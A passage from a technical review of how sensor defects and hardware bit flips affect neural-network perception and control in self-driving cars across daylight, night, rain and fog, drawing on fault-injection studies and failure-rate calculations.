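where the dark current is the charge that builds up each second without light. The model treats the dark current and the offset of a healthy pixel as zero.

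Suppose a hot pixel gathers 5,000 false electrons a second, and the camera at its lowest gain shows 10,000 electrons as level 255, full brightness. In a daytime exposure of 1 ms, the pixel gathers 5 false electrons, which raise its level by only 0.13. In a nighttime exposure of 30 ms at eight times the gain, it gathers 150 false electrons, which raise its level by 31, about 240 times as much. If the dark road around it yields 30 electrons per pixel, the road has a level of 6 and the hot pixel 37. Gamma correction raises these levels to about 48 and 107.

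Cool night air has the opposite effect, but a much weaker one. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) reports that the dark current of an astronomical sensor doubles with every 7.2 °C of warming, close to Lin and colleagues' 8 °C. At that rate, a sensor that is 14 °C cooler at night has about a quarter of the dark current, but the hot pixel still adds 60 times as much brightness as by day. Heat also produces hot pixels in undamaged sensors. *TEQUILA* (2026) attributes an astronomical instrument's many hot pixels at −10 °C simply to running the sensor relatively warm, and a car's camera usually runs much warmer than that.

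In one experiment with real cameras, covered by the forensics review, the number of noticeable defects rose from 34 to 250 as gain increased sixteenfold, from ISO 100 to ISO 1600. Demosaicing then enlarges each defect, because it uses the false reading to fill in colours at neighbouring pixels. After demosaicing and JPEG compression, two defects close together can spoil a block of 16 × 16 pixels. That is wider than a pedestrian 100 m away, who is 12 pixels wide even in the high-resolution example camera of Lin and colleagues. But such pairs are rare. A 20-megapixel sensor with 128 defects has about a 4% chance of having one.

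New defects appear suddenly, between one image and the next, and are normally permanent. Neutrons from cosmic rays seem to be the main cause, since sensors kept on a mountain or flown in aircraft developed more defects, roughly in line with the higher neutron density there. An empirical formula in the review implies that an 8-megapixel sensor with pixels 2 micrometres wide gains about 9 visible defects a year at ISO 400 and 18 at ISO 1600, though counts from eight cameras only partly matched the formula. Even at the higher rate, the sensor would gain only about 180 defects in ten years among its 8 million pixels, so isolated hot pixels probably matter less than a cracked lens. The mild result for dead pixels in the 2020 test may not apply to hot pixels at night, when they stand out most.

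### Where faults strike in the computer

Particles cause many of the soft errors in computers on the ground. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists three kinds: fast neutrons from cosmic rays that hit the silicon, slow neutrons that react with boron in the chip, and alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's materials. Smaller transistors and lower voltages make bit flips more likely because less charge separates a 0 from a 1. Low voltage can also cause errors when the computer reads or writes a memory cell. In main memory, heavy use of one row of cells can disturb the neighbouring rows.

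For SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a rate of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ flips per bit per nanosecond. If all 254 million bits of YOLOP's weights were stored in unprotected SRAM, one would flip about every 820 hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about 1,200 flips a day in total. This estimate is rough. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also cite a 10% chance of at least one flip a month in a network with more than ten million parameters, which implies a rate about ten times lower if each parameter has 32 bits.

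Ageing and manufacturing defects cause permanent faults, including stuck-at faults. These faults can affect many bits at once. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in the stacked memory used with graphics processors. One type of driver circuit in this memory serves 32 bits at a time and wears out sooner because it runs at a raised voltage. A single defective driver can corrupt all 32 bits.

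The location of a fault determines how many calculations it affects. A flipped bit in a weight persists from image to image, while one in a register may affect only a few calculations. A permanent defect in an arithmetic unit can cause an error every time the processor uses that unit, which may be thousands of times per image. A fault in the control logic can make the processor skip calculations or store results in the wrong place.

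### One flipped bit in a 32-bit number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a fraction f between 0 and 1. Its normal value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f).

For a weight of 0.5, the sign s and fraction f are 0 and the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, which gives 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds 2⁻²³ to f, which increases the weight by 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

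| Flipped bit | What 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit (0 to 1) | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit (0 to 1) | 0.50000006 |

Ko and colleagues show that most flips can do only limited damage. A sign flip changes a number by twice its size, and a flip in the fraction changes it by at most half its size. An exponent bit that flips from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero. An exponent bit that flips from 0 to 1 is the dangerous case, because it multiplies the number by 2 at the lowest position and by 2¹²⁸ at the top one. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights lie well inside that range. So in a typical weight, one bit in 32, or 3.1%, produces an enormous number when it flips.

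The number format determines how large an error a single bit flip can cause. Of the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 also has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one does just as much damage. FP16 has five, and the same flip gives 32,768. An 8-bit integer format stores a weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127, so a single flip can change it by at most 128 steps, or about 1 if the steps cover the range from −1 to 1.

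A network's size also affects how often bit flips make it fail. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of the parameters from a network that segments road scenes, with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller network was more sensitive to each bit flip because fewer of its parameters were superfluous. But it has about a hundredth as many bits for a particle to hit, so it could still fail less often per hour.

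### How later layers hide or spread the error

Many image networks pass their results through ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A corrupted weight in the next layer has no effect when it multiplies one of these zeros. If an enormous weight produces a negative result, ReLU sets that result to zero, which removes a feature but keeps the huge number out of later layers, whereas an enormous positive result passes through. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, discards a wrong value if a neighbour is larger, but it always keeps an enormous one.

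A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, so a wrong weight in the filter can affect every position in one output channel. A wrong activation affects only a 3 × 3 area around it after one layer with 3 × 3 filters, and a 5 × 5 area after two.

Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's results with stored numbers, can make an error worse. In the network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested, its scaling factors lay between 0.1 and 2 and were the most sensitive parameters. A factor between 1 and 2 has the exponent 01111111, and flipping the top bit makes all eight bits 1, which is the code for "not a number". The same flip turns a factor of 0.1 into about 3 × 10³⁷, which overflows to infinity when the network divides it by a small standard deviation. A "not a number" value spreads through the remaining layers and makes the whole output wrong, and an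 infinity usually does the same.

The damage from a fault in the last layer is simple enough to calculate in advance. The network distinguishes six classes and adds a fixed number, the bias, to each class's score at every pixel. If the top exponent bit of a bias flips, the network assigns that class to every pixel when the bias is positive and to none when it is negative. Assigning every pixel to a class that covers 45% of them makes the other 55% wrong, while never assigning a class that covers 4.4% makes only that 4.4% wrong. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated an average of 37% wrong pixels over the six biases and measured 34% when they injected faults.

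The share of wrong pixels thus depends on what is in the scene, and it is a poor measure of danger. If the missing class were lane markings, a 4.4% error would mean that the network had detected no lane lines.

Because so few bits are dangerous, the outcome depends largely on chance. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, running 100 trials at each error rate. At one flipped bit in a billion, accuracy hardly changed. At one in a hundred million, accuracy stayed reasonably high in most trials but fell almost to zero in some. At one in ten million, it fell almost to zero in most trials.

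### Phantom objects and a misleading score

Object detectors react just as unevenly, and average precision can exaggerate or hide the damage. Qutub and colleagues injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into activations and weights, in separate tests, while three detectors processed images from up to three datasets. With YOLOv3 on KITTI, a road-scene dataset, weight flips cut average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%, even though results changed for only 3.2% of the images.

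Phantoms with high confidence caused the drop. Each corrupted image gained 59 false objects on average, which makes about 1,900 over 1,000 images.

With Faster R-CNN, by contrast, bit flips in activations changed average precision by less than 0.1% on the same road scenes. But the flips corrupted the results for 0.7% of the images, and in those the detector lost a third of the objects it had previously found. These losses are only about 0.2% of all objects, too few to change the score much, but they could include a pedestrian ahead of the car.

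Qutub and colleagues therefore count images instead of objects. Their image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection, IVMOD, is

IVMOD = images with a silent change in the number of false or missed objects / all images processed.

Objects are counted by matching predicted boxes to true ones by overlap and class, ignoring confidence. Images whose calculation produces infinity or "not a number" are counted in a separate rate. Other metrics measure the severity of each corruption by how many false objects appear, what share of the true ones disappear, and how much of the image is affected.

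By this measure, a bit flip in an activation silently corrupted the network's output for 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and a bit flip in a weight did so for 1.5% to 4.2%. The rates for weights are around 3.1%, the share of bits that are top exponent bits, which fits the finding that almost all harmful weight flips were in that position.

When a bit flip corrupted the output, the effect was often drastic. With YOLOv3 on COCO, a general photo collection, flips in activations added an average of 333 false objects, and flips in weights added 198. On the KITTI road scenes, the false boxes from weight flips covered 81% of the image, leaving hardly any free road. Flips in the worst bit positions made some detectors lose up to about 90% of the objects they had found. Faster R-CNN produced almost no false objects but lost between 10% and 33% of the true ones on average.

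IVMOD needs to be read alongside the severity figures, because it counts one lost car in the distance the same as 300 phantom objects. Neither measure shows whether a lost object was in the path of the vehicle carrying the camera.

A phantom object in a single image may do little harm, because tracking software usually waits for several detections before it reports an object. A stuck-at fault can repeat the error often enough to pass this check. Qutub and colleagues tested 1,000 stuck-at-1 faults in activations and 1,000 in weights on a driving video of 126 images. They counted a phantom object as lasting if it appeared, allowing for movement, in at least 10 of 15 successive images (half a second of video).

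When the results are scaled to all 32 bit positions, 1.8% of faults in activations and 3% of faults in weights created lasting ghost objects. Among faults in the top exponent bit of a weight, 96% created them, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. Objects that stayed missing were much rarer.

These rates apply only to bits stuck at 1. Bits stuck at 0 are mostly harmless here, so if they are equally common, the rate for weights falls to about 1.5%. The test also used only one detector and about four seconds of video, which is too little to measure how much the rate varies between scenes.

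### Real processor faults rarely flip one bit

The object-detector tests above all change one bit at a time. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, examined how realistic this is for graphics processors, the chips that run many neural networks. They simulated part of a data-centre processor down to its logic gates, inserted one stuck-at fault at a time, and ran 63 small programs of additions, multiplications and matrix products. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, and 28,000 hung or triggered an error report.

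The silent cases contained 600 million wrong values. Of these, 51% were zeros, 1% were infinity or "not a number", and 48% were other wrong numbers. A check for infinity and "not a number" would therefore catch only 1% of the wrong values. Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of the other wrong numbers. Exponent bits flipped least often, although flipping them does the most damage in single-bit tests.

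The wrong values also formed regular patterns, for example repeating every 8 or 16 memory positions, because parallel calculations share circuits. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processor block's output, while faults in arithmetic units typically corrupted less.

The large share of zeros counts wrong values rather than faults, so a control fault that spoils thousands of values at once weighs heavily. The output memory also held zeros at the start of each test, so a skipped calculation left a zero. If a car's computer reuses the same memory for every image, a skipped calculation could instead leave a result from the previous image.

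How realistic single-bit tests are depends on the fault they represent. They remain a reasonable model of a particle that flips one bit of a stored weight, since Tung and colleagues studied neither temporary faults nor defects in memory cells. For permanent defects in a processor's logic, single-bit tests probably exaggerate how often enormous values and large numbers of phantom objects occur, because they hit the top exponent bit too often. They also understate how much of the calculation goes wrong, because they change one value where a real defect can change many. An activation of zero indicates to the next layer that a feature is absent, so real defects may cause more missed objects and fewer phantoms than Qutub and colleagues found. Confirming this would require a test with an object detector, preferably on a car's processor.

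Memory faults that affect many bits, however, can be more likely than single-bit flips to create an enormous weight. If a defective driver circuit scrambles all 32 bits of a weight at random, the top exponent bit ends up as 1 half the time, so the fault is 16 times as likely to create an enormous weight as a random single-bit flip. Engineers therefore cannot convert a failure rate of 3% per flipped bit into a failure rate per hardware fault unless they know which faults occur in the chip and how often.

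Comparisons between daylight and night are more reliable than absolute rates if both conditions use the same bit flips. But a comparison based on single-bit flips may not hold for other faults, because a block of zeroed activations may interact with darkness differently from the one enormous weight that a bit flip can produce.

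## Why can the same fault cause an error in one condition and not in another?

The danger of a fault in a given condition is a conditional probability:

q(f, c) = P(failure | fault f is present and the condition is c).

If a stuck bit makes the car leave its lane on 3 of 1,000 rainy drives, q is 0.3% for that bit in rain, when failure means leaving the lane. A rainy drive can also fail without any fault, so q normally includes only failures that don't happen in the same drive without the fault. Engineers often average q over many faults and report, for example, that "2% of bit flips cause a failure at night".

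The value of q doesn't depend on how often faults occur. It can be higher in rain than in sunshine even though rain doesn't make cosmic rays flip more bits. There are four possible reasons: the network detects objects by a smaller margin, the fault meets different data, the scene uses different parts of the network, or the road conditions leave less room for a mistake. Most of the experiments behind these explanations did not vary the weather, so applying them to night, rain and fog is partly inference.

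### A smaller margin of detection

A detector gives each candidate object a raw score, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), converts into a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the detector accepts every candidate with a raw score above 0, which corresponds to a confidence above 0.5, and a pedestrian scores 3.0 in clear air and 0.4 in fog (invented figures). Without a fault, the detector finds the pedestrian in both conditions. A fault that subtracts 1.0 from the score leaves 2.0 in clear air but −0.6 in fog, so the detector misses the pedestrian only in fog.

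Phantom objects can arise in the same way. If an empty patch of road scores −4 when dry and −0.5 when wet, because a reflection makes it look like a vehicle, a fault that adds 1.0 creates a phantom only on the wet road.

These examples assume that the fault shifts the score equally in both conditions, but it may not. A corrupted weight multiplies the activation that reaches it, so fog can reduce the shift by weakening that activation. If fog reduced the shift from 1.0 to 0.22, the pedestrian's score would stay positive, at 0.18. The margin therefore has to be compared with the size of the shift in the same condition.

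Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, put this comparison into a formula. They assume that many small errors spread through the network and add up to a bell-curve error in each output score. If the fault-free scores of two classes differ by g, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of σ, then

P(correct) = Φ(g / (√2 × σ)),

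where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because both scores vary. With σ = 1, a gap of 3.0 gives a correct answer in 98% of cases and a gap of 0.4 in only 61%.

Huang and colleagues extended the formula to more classes and tested it on two image classifiers at 31 bit-error rates. When they ran one correctly recognised image 10,000 times at each rate, the formula came close to the measured accuracy. It fitted less well for 10,000 different images because it leaves out the differences between them. A poorer fit would be expected if some images have much smaller margins than others. The formula does not suit a single flip in a high exponent bit, because one very large error does not average out into a bell curve.

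The same idea applies to a single neuron. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose neurons output only the sign of a weighted sum. If the inputs are also +1 or −1, flipping one weight changes the sum by 2. A neuron with a sum of 7 therefore keeps its output through any three flips, while the output of a neuron with a sum of 1 can change after one. The sum depends on the image, so the number of flips the neuron tolerates does too.

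Stop-sign simulations by Vassilev and colleagues showed that bad conditions lower detection scores. Huang and colleagues tested how a margin protects against faults, but not in fog. We can infer from the two results that a fault is more likely to cause an error in fog, but only if fog shrinks the margin more than it shrinks the fault's effect.

### The data that a fault meets

A stuck-at fault changes the data only when the affected bit should have held the other value. Suppose the top bit of an 8-bit pixel, which is worth 128, is stuck at 1. A daylight pixel of 180 already has a 1 there and does not change, but a night pixel of 20 becomes 148. If the bit is stuck at 0 instead, the daylight pixel falls to 52 and the night pixel stays at 20. Either day or night can therefore be the worse condition, depending on the stuck value.

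The number of changed pixels is also a poor measure of the damage. If a whole night scene lies below 128, the bit stuck at 1 brightens every pixel by 128 but preserves the differences between them. The fault does more harm when a scene has values on both sides of 128. In clear air, the white car has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt behind it 60. The fault raises the asphalt to 188, which cuts the contrast from 140 to 12 and nearly hides the car. In the fog calculated earlier for the same scene, the car has a brightness of 216 and the asphalt 184, so the fault changes neither.

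Whether a real processor defect causes an error can depend just as strongly on the data. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced missing files at Facebook to one core of one processor. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, the core returned 0 every time instead of 156, but it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². It also got 1.1⁶⁸ wrong and 1.1⁷⁸ right. The software used such results as file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and left them out of a database. Tests on hundreds of thousands of the company's machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors. These were data-centre processors, so the numbers do not carry over to cars, but the faulty core shows that a permanently defective chip can pass one test and fail a nearly identical one.

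*LLM-PRISM* explains that a permanent defect in a graphics processor produces a visible error only if the data pass through the defective part of the circuit in a way that exposes it, or if voltage, clock frequency or heat pushes the circuit past its limits. Because weather affects the computer's temperature, a defect that appears only when the computer is hot would be more likely to cause an error on a sunny afternoon than on a cool, rainy night.

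The original value also determines how much harm a flipped bit does. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TreeFI* using ResNet8, a small image classifier. They flipped each of two exponent bits 65,536 times in the activations of one layer. Flipping the same bit barely changed accuracy for some ranges of the original activation but reduced it sharply for others. For instance, flipping the top exponent bit turns an activation of 0.5 into an enormous number but an activation of 3 into almost zero.

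Activations differ from image to image, so darkness or fog should change the proportion of flips that are harmful. It is hard to predict whether that proportion would rise or fall, and Bires and colleagues did not compare weather conditions. Stored weights are the same in all weather, so a fault in a weight either changes it in the same way in every condition or never changes it. If the result still differs between conditions, the cause must be something other than a difference in the weight.

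### Different scenes use different parts of the network

A fault that changes a weight by e causes an error of e × a, where a is the activation that the weight multiplies. For example, a channel that responds to bright spots in dark surroundings, such as headlamps, might have an activation of 0 on a sunny road and 4 at night. Changing the weight by 0.5 would then cause no error on the sunny road and an error of 2.0 at night. A fault in a channel that responds to the fine grain of asphalt could instead cause an error by day and none at night, because the grain disappears in the dark.

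A fault in a weight has no effect when the weight's input is zero, because the product is still zero. However, it is an inference that a particular driving network uses different weights in different conditions. Engineers could check this without injecting faults by recording each layer's activations in day, night, rain and fog, and counting how often each weight receives a zero in each condition.

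Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, measured how much the effect of faults varies between images, whatever the reason. They flipped random bits in the input images and in the layers of two networks, AlexNet for classifying small photographs and YOLO for detecting objects in what they describe as an autonomous-vehicle dataset. An image's vulnerability is its accuracy without faults minus its accuracy with faults. If the network recognises the object in every fault-free run and in 70% of faulty runs, the vulnerability is 0.3.

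Some images were extremely sensitive, while others had a vulnerability near zero. Vulnerability varied less between images for YOLO than for AlexNet. Injecting more flips raised vulnerability and widened the differences between images.

The images carry no weather labels, so the experiment cannot show whether night or rain made them more vulnerable. A value near zero could mean that the network resists the faults, or that it misread the image even without them, so its accuracy was already zero and could not fall. A set of very dark images could therefore look robust because the network recognises nothing in them.

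Xue and colleagues also trained a small second network to predict whether an image or a layer would be more vulnerable than average. Its predictions were correct more than 95% of the time on several tasks, including YOLO's, so vulnerability must depend on more than which bits flip. However, the 95% figure combines images and layers, and layers may be easier to predict because the same ones recur with every image.

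### When a wrong output becomes dangerous

A fault has to corrupt the output, and the corrupted output has to cause a failure:

q = P(wrong output) × P(failure | wrong output),

with both probabilities taken for the same fault and condition. The second factor can rise in bad weather even if the first stays the same. Take a car at 80 km/h that recognises a stationary vehicle 90 m ahead. It needs 54 m to stop on a dry road and 71 m on a wet one, by the formula and friction values used earlier. If a fault delays recognition by one second, the car travels another 22 m. It then stops 14 m before the vehicle on the dry road but hits it on the wet one, where it is about 3 m short.

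Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this reserve the safety potential:

δ = distance free of obstacles − distance needed to stop.

The safety margin δ is calculated both along the road and sideways, where the lane boundary counts as an obstacle. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one motorway example, another car cuts in and δ drops from 20 m to 2 m. A fault that then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 causes a crash.

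Such moments are rare, so Jha and colleagues searched for them with a method they call Bayesian fault injection. They first ran each simulated drive without faults and recorded the car's state at every camera image. They then used a Bayesian network, trained on drives with and without faults, to predict the car's next speed, heading and steering angle if one output of the driving software took a false value. From these predictions, the software calculated the new stopping distance and δ. The researchers ran the full simulation only for faults that this calculation marked as critical.

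The search covered three urban drives with 2,400 scenes each and 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, for a total of 295,200 combinations. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days per drive. The search took less than 4 hours and found 561 critical faults, which took another 54 hours to simulate. Jha and colleagues define a hazard as coming within 1 m of an obstacle or moving 0.8 m from the lane centre. Of the 561 faults, 460 created a hazard, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes (0.9%).

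A drive with no other vehicle in the car's lane had no critical scenes. On another drive, critical scenes occurred when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. The third drive also had critical scenes in bends. When the lane markings vanished from its data, the car could follow a vehicle ahead, but in a bend with no vehicle to follow, the same fault was dangerous.

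Jha and colleagues contrast these results with 5,000 random injections, none of which caused a hazard. The contrast partly reflects a difference between the faults. At least 2,400 of the random injections flipped bits in a graphics processor, and only 1.9% of those changed the commands to the steering, throttle or brakes. If 460 of the 295,200 combinations are dangerous, 5,000 random draws from that list should include about eight dangerous ones. The search selected dangerous faults, so its 82% success rate (460 of 561) is not the probability that an ordinary fault causes a failure.

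The study did not compare weather conditions, and its stopping-distance model leaves out weather and road surface. The study also used a lidar alongside two cameras. The search never selected faults that corrupt the camera's object classification, probably because the software could still rely on the lidar. Such a fault might be critical in a camera-only car.

Two other simulations confirm that the driving situation matters. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* compares faults that start at random times with faults that start in risky moments, such as when the car is close behind another and closing in. With the same method of selecting weight bits, starting faults in risky moments raised the share of drives with an unsafe following distance from 31% to 42%, and the share with a lane departure from 68% to 76%. With 400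 drives per method, chance is unlikely to explain either increase, but it could explain the rise in forward collisions from 21.5% to 24.5%. The random times already fell in a fast part of the drive, so the comparison probably understates the effect of timing.

In the tests by Yuan and Kurdahi, the manoeuvre mattered more as the fault became more severe. When the rig dropped 10% of camera images, completion rates differed widely between vehicle following and overtaking, but when it dropped 1%, the car completed at least 97% of drives in every manoeuvre. Bit flips in the control software did the most damage, and those in the perception software did the least. The control software flips were especially damaging in bends, where a steering error quickly takes the car off course.

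### When the condition makes no difference, or helps

Fog matters most for faults of medium size. In the example with scores of 3.0 in clear air and 0.4 in fog, the system detects both pedestrians if a fault subtracts 0.2 and misses both if it subtracts 5.0. Only a fault that subtracts between 0.4 and 3.0 causes an error in fog but not in clear air.

Many of the worst bit flips are far above that range. In the stuck-at tests by Qutub and colleagues, 96% of faults in the top exponent bit of a weight already created lasting phantoms, so bad weather could raise that share by at most four percentage points. The weather may therefore have little effect on whether a flip in a 32-bit weight corrupts the detections. It should matter more in 8-bit integer networks, where flips cause smaller errors. It may also matter more for missed objects than for phantoms, because Qutub and colleagues found that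 flips in lower exponent bits caused some of the misses.

A fault can't make a network miss an object that it was already missing. Suppose a network detects 90 of 100 pedestrians by day and 30 of 100 on a rainy night. A fault that deletes every detection removes 90 by day and 30 at night, so it seems three times as harmful by day, although the network ends up detecting no pedestrians in either condition. If a milder fault removes 9 detections in each condition, the loss is 9% of the pedestrians present in both cases, but as a share of those detected without the fault, it is 10% by day and 30% at night. A comparison between conditions therefore has to state which total it divides by.

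A fault can even correct a mistake. Qutub and colleagues saw cases in which a fault created a box that happened to match a real object the network had missed. The network misses more objects in bad conditions, so there are more chances for such a match. A measure such as theirs, which counts any change in the number of errors, can therefore rise at night without the output becoming worse.

### The failure rate over all conditions

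Engineers who want one figure for a car's whole working life have to weight each condition by how often the car drives in it:

failure rate = λ × Σ w(c) × q(c),

where λ is the number of faults per hour, w(c) is the share of driving time in condition c, and q(c) is the failure probability in that condition, averaged over the faults. Here is an example in which all figures are invented:

| Condition | Share of time | Failure probability per fault | Product |
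|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 80% | 0.1% | 0.080% |
| Rain | 15% | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Dry night | 5% | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.170% |

Rain accounts for 15% of the time but 44% of the failures (0.075/0.170). At one fault per 1,000 hours, the car would have 1.7 fault-related failures per million hours, while a team that tested only in dry daylight would predict 1.0.

If the fault rate depends on the condition, λ belongs inside the sum. For example, if the computer runs cooler and has half as many faults per hour in rain, the contribution from rain falls to 0.0375%, the total to 0.1325%, and the share of failures in rain to 28%.

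The weights also help decide where to test. Bires and colleagues divide their injections among ranges of activation values in proportion to w × √(r(1 − r)), where w is how often a range occurs and r is a rough estimate of its risk. This standard rule of stratified sampling also works for weather conditions. With the invented figures, 66% of the test runs should be in dry daylight, 27% in rain and 7% at night. Rain's share of the test runs is almost twice its share of driving time because results in rain vary more. The rule minimises the error in the estimate of the overall rate, so a team that mainly wants to compare rain with daylight should test more in rain than the rule suggests.

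The formula works for a brief fault that occurs in only one condition. A permanent fault that appears on a sunny afternoon may still be there when night falls or rain begins. Suppose that each fault is either always or never harmful in a given condition, and that nobody notices it until the car has driven in all three. If every fault that is harmful by day or at night is also harmful in rain, 0.5% of faults eventually cause a failure. If no fault is harmful in more than one condition, 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9% do. Both figures are well above 0.17%. Engineers cannot tell which is closer to the truth from separate averages for each condition, so they have to test the same faults in every condition.

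## What do experiments that vary both conditions and faults show?

Hegde and colleagues provide the most detailed results. In simulated drives in Turin, they corrupted the lane-finding network YOLOP on three roads, each in daylight, at night and in rain. They report that the car left its lane 2 times in daylight, 3 times at night and 9 times in rain. Other groups have also injected faults in several kinds of weather, but most of them published only pooled results or no figures, so any conclusion depends heavily on how reliable the Turin results are.

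### How the Turin team chose its faults

One simulated drive takes about 13 seconds of computing. Repeating it for each of YOLOP's 7.94 million weights, in all nine combinations of road and condition, would take about 264,000 hours, or 30 years. Hegde and colleagues instead used a two-step method called TIARA, which took about 6,650 hours.

They began by screening the weights without driving. For each combination, they took three camera images from critical moments, such as another car crossing the lane line. They flipped one bit in one weight, ran the network on the images, measured how far the detected lane centre moved, then restored the weight and went on to the next. The largest shift was 4 cm on the straight road, 50 cm on the winding road and 1.3 m on the road with an obstacle.

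They then simulated full drives with the most damaging faults, 1,000 for each combination and 9,000 in all. Each drive lasts 23 seconds on a three-lane highway with broken lane lines. The car travels at only 12 km/h in these lane-centring tests, so it covers about 77 m. The winding road bends to the left, and the "obstacle" is another car that moves over from the right after 2 seconds and can hide the lane markings.

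Hegde and colleagues say they flipped the most significant bit of each weight, but it is unclear which bit they mean. In a 32-bit floating-point number, the most significant bit is strictly the sign bit, but engineers sometimes use the term for the top exponent bit. The largest shift on the straight road was 4 cm, which fits sign flips better, because flipping the top exponent bit usually makes a weight so large that it would ruin the lane output. Until the team clarifies this, comparing its rates with those of other studies is risky.

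### Results by road and condition

A fault counts as critical if it raises the largest steering wheel angle or the largest lateral (sideways) acceleration of the drive to more than 1.5 times the fault-free value. For passenger comfort the limit is fixed. A fault counts if an average of the car's accelerations, weighted by how strongly people feel them, exceeds 0.315 m/s². The table gives the share of the 1,000 faults that crossed each limit:

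| Measure and road | Daylight | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration, straight | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| Lateral acceleration, winding | 6.5% | 3.1% | 39.7% |
| Lateral acceleration, obstacle | 44.4% | 66.0% | 44.8% |
| Steering angle, straight | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Steering angle, winding | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Steering angle, obstacle | 12.6% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| Discomfort, straight | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
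| Discomfort, winding | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Discomfort, obstacle | 1.8% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Lane changes (number) | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Faults did more harm at night than in daylight in eight of the nine percentage rows, and more in rain than in daylight, also in eight. Rain was worse than night on all three measures on the straight and winding roads, but night was worse on all three when there was an obstacle.

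Hegde and colleagues attribute the high figures on the obstacle road to the other car, which left too few lane markings for the network to find the lane centre. They attribute the lane changes in rain to the fault combined with water drops that disturbed the camera image. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately, for example by removing the drops while keeping the rest of the rain.

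### Does the weather matter more than the road?

Hegde and colleagues conclude that weather correlates more strongly with system failures than road complexity does. They base this on the lane changes but do not break them down by road, so the counts cannot support the comparison.

The other measures, by contrast, vary more between roads than between conditions. Averaged over the three roads, the share of faults with a critical steering effect is 5% in daylight, 14% in rain and 24% at night, a spread of 19 percentage points. Averaged over the three conditions, it is 1% on the winding road, 2% on the straight road and 39% on the obstacle road, a spread of 38 points. For lateral acceleration, the spread is 13 points between conditions and 48 between roads. For discomfort, it is 0.9 points between conditions and 1.7 between roads.

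On average, the road matters more than the weather in these results, but the effect of each depends on the other. Night raised the share of critical steering effects from 12.6% to 70.2% on the obstacle road, but only from 0.5% to 0.8% on the winding road. Testing night driving on the winding road alone would have missed the large effect of darkness on the obstacle road.

### Are the thresholds to blame?

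Each combination has its own fault-free baseline, so the threshold varies with the weather. The steering threshold on the obstacle road is 0.075 radians (about 4 degrees) at night, 0.12 by day and about 0.26 in rain. The low threshold at night must inflate the share there to some extent.

It cannot explain the whole increase, though. About 60% of the faults on the obstacle road at night turned the wheel by more than 1.5 radians, twenty times the threshold. In daylight, fewer than 10% of faults caused a deviation of more than 1 radian. In rain, the threshold is more than twice as high as in daylight, yet nearly three times as many faults crossed it, so a common threshold would have widened the gap between rain and daylight.

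A more serious problem is that Hegde and colleagues used a single fault-free drive as the baseline for each combination, so they could not tell how much drives differ by chance. One of their side experiments suggests that the chance differences are large. In daylight, they also drove with 200 faults in layers where the screening had found no effect on the lane centre. On the obstacle road, the wheel still turned by up to 0.24 radians, twice the threshold for a critical effect. Lateral acceleration reached 0.37 m/s², about four times its threshold of 0.09.

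The averages show the same pattern, which suggests that it isn't limited to a few unusual drives. The root-mean-square acceleration with these supposedly harmless faults was 0.08 m/s², higher than the largest single value in the fault-free drive, 0.06 m/s². Either the faults are not harmless or, more likely, the baseline drive was unusually smooth. In both cases, an unknown part of the 44.4% in daylight is unrelated to the faults under test.

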